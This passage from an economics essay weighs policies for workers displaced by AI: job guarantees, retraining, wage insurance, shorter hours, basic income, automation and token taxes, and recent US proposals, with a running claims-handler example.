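A job guarantee removes the handler's fear of dismissal, but the insurer may pay for work it does not need. If AI halves the hours required, sales do not grow and 10 per cent of the staff leave each year, the workforce takes more than six years to halve. Guarantees are therefore cheapest for firms that are growing or have high staff turnover. Guarantees also keep up the spending of the people they cover.

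Retraining has a mixed record. Benjamin Hyman (2018) compared American workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition and got government-funded training with similar workers who did not. The trained group earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more each year. Randomised trials of programmes that train people for jobs in a particular industry have found larger gains, roughly a tenth to a third of earnings. Those programmes screen their applicants and mostly serve low-paid workers, so the results may not apply to accountants, especially if AI is improving at the work they retrain for.

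The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends pilots of wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job. The United States used to offer this to people over 50 who had lost jobs to trade. It paid half the gap for up to two years, to a limit of $10,000, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. However, the $50,000 limit would have excluded an accountant whose pay fell from $90,000 to $60,000.

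Shorter hours at the same pay give workers time instead of money. In 2022, 61 British organisations with about 2,900 staff tried a four-day week for six months, and 56 continued afterwards. Average hours fell from 38 to 34 a week, revenue held up, and far fewer people resigned. A larger study by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) covered 141 organisations in six countries and found less burnout and better health than at 12 that kept their usual hours. All of these employers had volunteered, so the results show that some firms can do this but are weak evidence about firms whose managers oppose it.

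Suppose the claims handler values an hour at home at $30, twice as much as an idle hour at her desk. If the insurer gives her 12 of the 20 hours she saves, she gains $360 a week, the same as from the 30 per cent bonus. But those 12 hours cost the firm $720, twice as much as the bonus, so time off makes sense only for people who value it highly. Workers can at least trust it more easily than a share of savings that the firm calculates itself. Time off also gives firms more reason to automate because it raises the cost of labour. Paying $2,400 for a 32-hour week, for example, works out at $75 an hour instead of $60.

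### Six policies in one model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies in their model, where competing firms automate too much because most of the sales lost when a firm automates are its rivals' sales. The table applies their formulas to the earlier example of ten firms, in which each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for all of them.

| Policy | Each firm automates | Jointly best |
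|---|---|---|
| Equal cash payments to everyone | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Workers receive 30% of profits | 66.0% | 35% |
| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 52.5% (the five), 66.5% (the rest) | 35% |
| Retraining raises the income that displaced workers replace from 30% to 75% | 68.8% | 57.5% |
| Tax of 0.315 per automated task (the wage is 1) | 35% | 35% |

Cash payments bring every firm more sales, but a firm gets the same extra sales whether it automates a little or a lot. Automating 66.5 per cent of its tasks instead of 35 per cent still adds about 0.05 to its profit per task. A 20 per cent tax on profits reduces that gain to 0.04, so the firm still chooses to automate more.

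The automation tax works because the bill rises with each task the firm automates. Each task destroys 0.35 of sales, and the tax charges the firm for the nine tenths that its rivals lose:

tax per automated task = sales lost × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms) = 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315

The firm's saving falls from 0.7 to 0.385, and after its own lost sales of 0.035 it has reason to automate only 35 per cent.

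At that level each firm pays 0.11 per task in tax and gains only 0.06 from automating. Firms end up poorer than before AI unless the government returns the revenue to them, in which case displaced workers get nothing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the money on retraining and income support, which would also reduce lost sales and therefore the tax firms need to pay.

The right tax rate depends on how much of their income displaced workers would replace, which nobody knows yet. If they replaced 75 per cent, the tax should be 0.11 instead of 0.315. If they ended up earning a fifth more than before, the government should subsidise automation by 0.09 a task. The rate would also be much lower if most of what firms spend on AI and integration came back to them as sales, a possibility the model excludes. The comparison therefore shows which policies could correct the problem, but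 not whether the problem is large enough to need one.

### What cash payments do

Scott Santens, who campaigns for a universal basic income, objects in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume their result by treating basic income as a fixed sum that changes nobody's behaviour. He argues that people with a secure income can afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a good job, so they replace more of the income they lost. They might also pay more for things that people make.

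The largest American trial gives his argument little support. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who got $50 a month. The recipients of the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less, had about $1,500 a year less income apart from the payments, and did not find better jobs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, helped pay for the study and had no obvious reason to want a disappointing result. However, the recipients were not displaced professionals, and a temporary payment may affect people less than a permanent one.

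Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a state oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, cited by Santens, found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment and increased part-time work. They suggest that recipients' spending created jobs, which offset any tendency to work less. The dividend has mostly been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, too little to replace a salary.

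Both studies suggest that modest payments would relieve the spending channel without causing many people to stop work.

### The case against taxing automation

Tax inspectors cannot see when a task is automated, so a levy on layoffs caused by AI would rely on firms to admit the cause. It would also miss the people they never hired. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens, rates such levies as hard to audit and token taxes as easy. But *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) objects that AI providers can redefine a token, and cites an estimate that the price per token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a fixed charge of one cent on tokens that cost $1 would be a 1 per cent tax this year and a 200 per cent tax next year, when the same tokens would cost half a cent. A tax on the value of AI sales would avoid this, but someone would still have to decide what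 counts as AI. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) ask whether the electricity that runs a search engine counts, since searches produce data for training models.

Firms can also move to avoid a tax. Faivre and Cen expect companies to look for the lowest taxes, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts tax havens unless governments cooperate. A tax on AI sales to domestic customers would be harder to avoid than one on data centres, because it applies wherever the servers are. The insurer could still avoid it by sending its claims work to an office abroad, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a country acting alone might lose activity this way.

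Even a tax that nobody can avoid may waste resources. In the earlier example, a person does a task for $40, and AI does it for $35, including $25 of computing and the cost of checking. A $6 tax raises the cost of using AI to $41, so the firm goes back to the person. The work now uses $5 more of resources and the government collects nothing. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, advise governments to tax AI services that consumers buy and to exempt firms' purchases. Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which would benefit from the exemption.

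This advice conflicts with an automation tax, which falls on firms' purchases. Korinek and Lockwood ask how to raise money at the least cost, and their analysis leaves out the sales that one firm loses when another lays off workers. If those losses are large, a tax that discourages automation offsets some of the waste. In their technical paper, they also accept that taxing labour-replacing technology could steer inventors towards tools that help workers, though only while labour is still worth a good deal.

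They would tax AI capital directly only in a distant future where AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce. In their simplest model, the government should then take a fraction 1 − β of this capital each year, where β is how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. If β is 0.96, the tax is 4 per cent a year. A more impatient society should take more and accept slower growth.

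Other economists find a case for a small tax even without the spending problem. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, calculate that the best tax on robots is 7 per cent in the first decade, 3 per cent in the second, 1 per cent in the third and zero after that. In their model, older workers in routine jobs cannot change occupation, and taxing robots narrows the gap between their pay and other workers' pay. Young people can choose another occupation, so the tax disappears once the older workers retire. A government would be tempted to keep extending it, because there would always be routine workers worth helping.

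AI has so far reversed that pattern in programming, where experienced people keep their jobs and firms hire fewer beginners. A temporary tax makes less sense if young people can train for another occupation, but more sense if nobody can tell them which occupations are safe. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once knowledge workers start to consider manual jobs.

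Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning also estimate a low tax rate, 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value (Dizikes 2022, *Should we tax robots?*), using evidence of how robots changed wages at different levels of income. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, they add that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises, because each further robot has less effect on wages.

Rates like these would hardly slow the automation of office work. In the ten-firm example, AI costs 0.3 per task, so a 7 per cent tax adds 0.021 and reduces automation from 66.5 to 64.4 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax would more than double the price of AI. For the task where AI needs $4 of computing and saves $26, a tax would have to reach 650 per cent of the computing cost before the firm went back to using a person.

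Governments could instead tax labour and machines more equally, which would not require them to define AI. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that American taxes took at least a quarter of what firms paid for labour but only about 5 per cent of the return on equipment and software.

### What companies, unions and legislators propose

American proposals to tax AI multiplied before the midterms. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts them by who would pay, from data-centre operators to employers. It cites a survey in which 64 per cent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies, so legislators had an electoral interest in proposing such taxes.

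The bill by Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs is the one most closely tied to jobs. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, explains that large AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever was more. The rates would rise as unemployment rose above 5 per cent, and the money would create jobs in construction, childcare and care for older people. The tax would raise little at first, since 3 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is $300 million, or less than a dollar for each American.

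Other Democrats would tax infrastructure or profits. Elizabeth Warren wants a tax based partly on the energy data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Mark Kelly's "AI Horizon Fund" would use taxes on technology firms to address job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). A bill by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would instead refund employers 30 per cent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Osmonbekov describes nothing in the bill that would raise the trained employees' pay.

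Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The shares would go into a public fund, which would pay dividends and finance housing and other needs (Roll Call, 2026: *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*). *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) gives the fund an estimated value of $7 trillion, enough for about $1,000 a person from a 5 per cent dividend. That depends on share prices and on loss-making companies being able to pay dividends. Still, the fund would give property to people who have little. The poorer half of American households hold less than 3 per cent of the country's wealth (Barr, 2026: *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*).

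Korinek and Lockwood like public shareholdings because the public's income then rises automatically if AI succeeds, without a yearly tax that discourages investment. But they warn that investors may see a one-time levy as expropriation and expect another. Norway avoided this problem by saving its oil income and buying shares on the open market. Its fund is worth about $2 trillion and pays for around a fifth of government spending, but it makes no direct payments to citizens.

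AI companies have made proposals too. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to Axios that about 3 per cent of AI revenue could go to the government for redistribution. He admitted that this was against his economic interest, but it would cost Anthropic's owners far less than Sanders's levy. In 2021 Altman proposed an "American Equity Fund", to which large companies would give 2.5 per cent of their value in shares each year. Faivre and Cen note that OpenAI revived the idea in a recent policy paper. Such a fund would give every citizen a stake in OpenAI's success, which could make voters less keen to restrict it.

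Unions' first demand is the right to bargain. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, launched a campaign to give workers a say in how employers use AI. Bargaining rights would strengthen the unions, but they are also the only proposal in this section that would let staff negotiate terms before they reveal what they know.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which technology companies help to fund, sees no need to change what governments tax. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, calculates that labour's share would have to fall from 57 to 52 per cent in a single year for tax revenue to drop, and to about 21 per cent within ten years for revenue to stay below its starting level. She argues that taxing capital more would discourage investment and slow the adoption of AI.

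Her test is too easy to pass, because revenue only has to avoid falling in dollars, while the economy and the cost of pensions and health care keep growing. At her tax rate of 17 per cent, a fall in labour's share from 57 to 50 per cent would cost the government about 1.2 per cent of GDP, or 7 per cent of its revenue. Taxes on the extra capital income, which she leaves out, would recover some of that. Her warning about investment is fair, so a badly designed tax to share the gains could cause the adoption stall that sharing is supposed to prevent.

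### Voters and the claims handler

The table sets each instrument against the four channels. The entries on cooperation and politics are judgements, since hardly anyone has tested these measures with AI.

| Instrument | Price: does it favour AI or staff? | Supports spending? | Encourages staff to share know-how? | Likely to satisfy voters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit sharing | Staff, if it replaces fixed pay | A little | In small teams | Little |
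| Employee shares | Neither | A little | Hardly, in large firms | Little |
| Job guarantee | Neither | Yes, for those covered | Yes, with a bonus | Only those covered |
| Retraining and wage insurance | Neither | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Shorter hours, same pay | AI | Yes, for those employed | Yes, if staff keep enough of the time | Probably |
| Large automation tax | Staff | Yes, in theory | No | Probably |
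| Small tax on AI sales | Hardly any effect | Depends on how the money is spent | No | Probably |
| Tax on capital income | Staff, if it deters investment | Depends on how the money is spent | No | Probably |
| Cash for everyone | Neither | Yes | Hardly | Partly |
| Public fund that owns shares | Neither | A little | Hardly | Possibly |

Sanders's fund would pay the claims handler about $19 a week whether or not she revealed her method. Keeping the method secret would still be worth $300 a week more to her than telling her manager and getting a higher target, so she could support the fund and go on hiding it.

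Wage insurance would affect her decision, because it pays only if she loses her job. If it covered half of what dismissal would cost her, the 30 per cent bonus would make up for the risk in one year instead of two. A guaranteed job with the same bonus would persuade her at once, but it would not help a 23-year-old voter whom the insurer decided not to hire.
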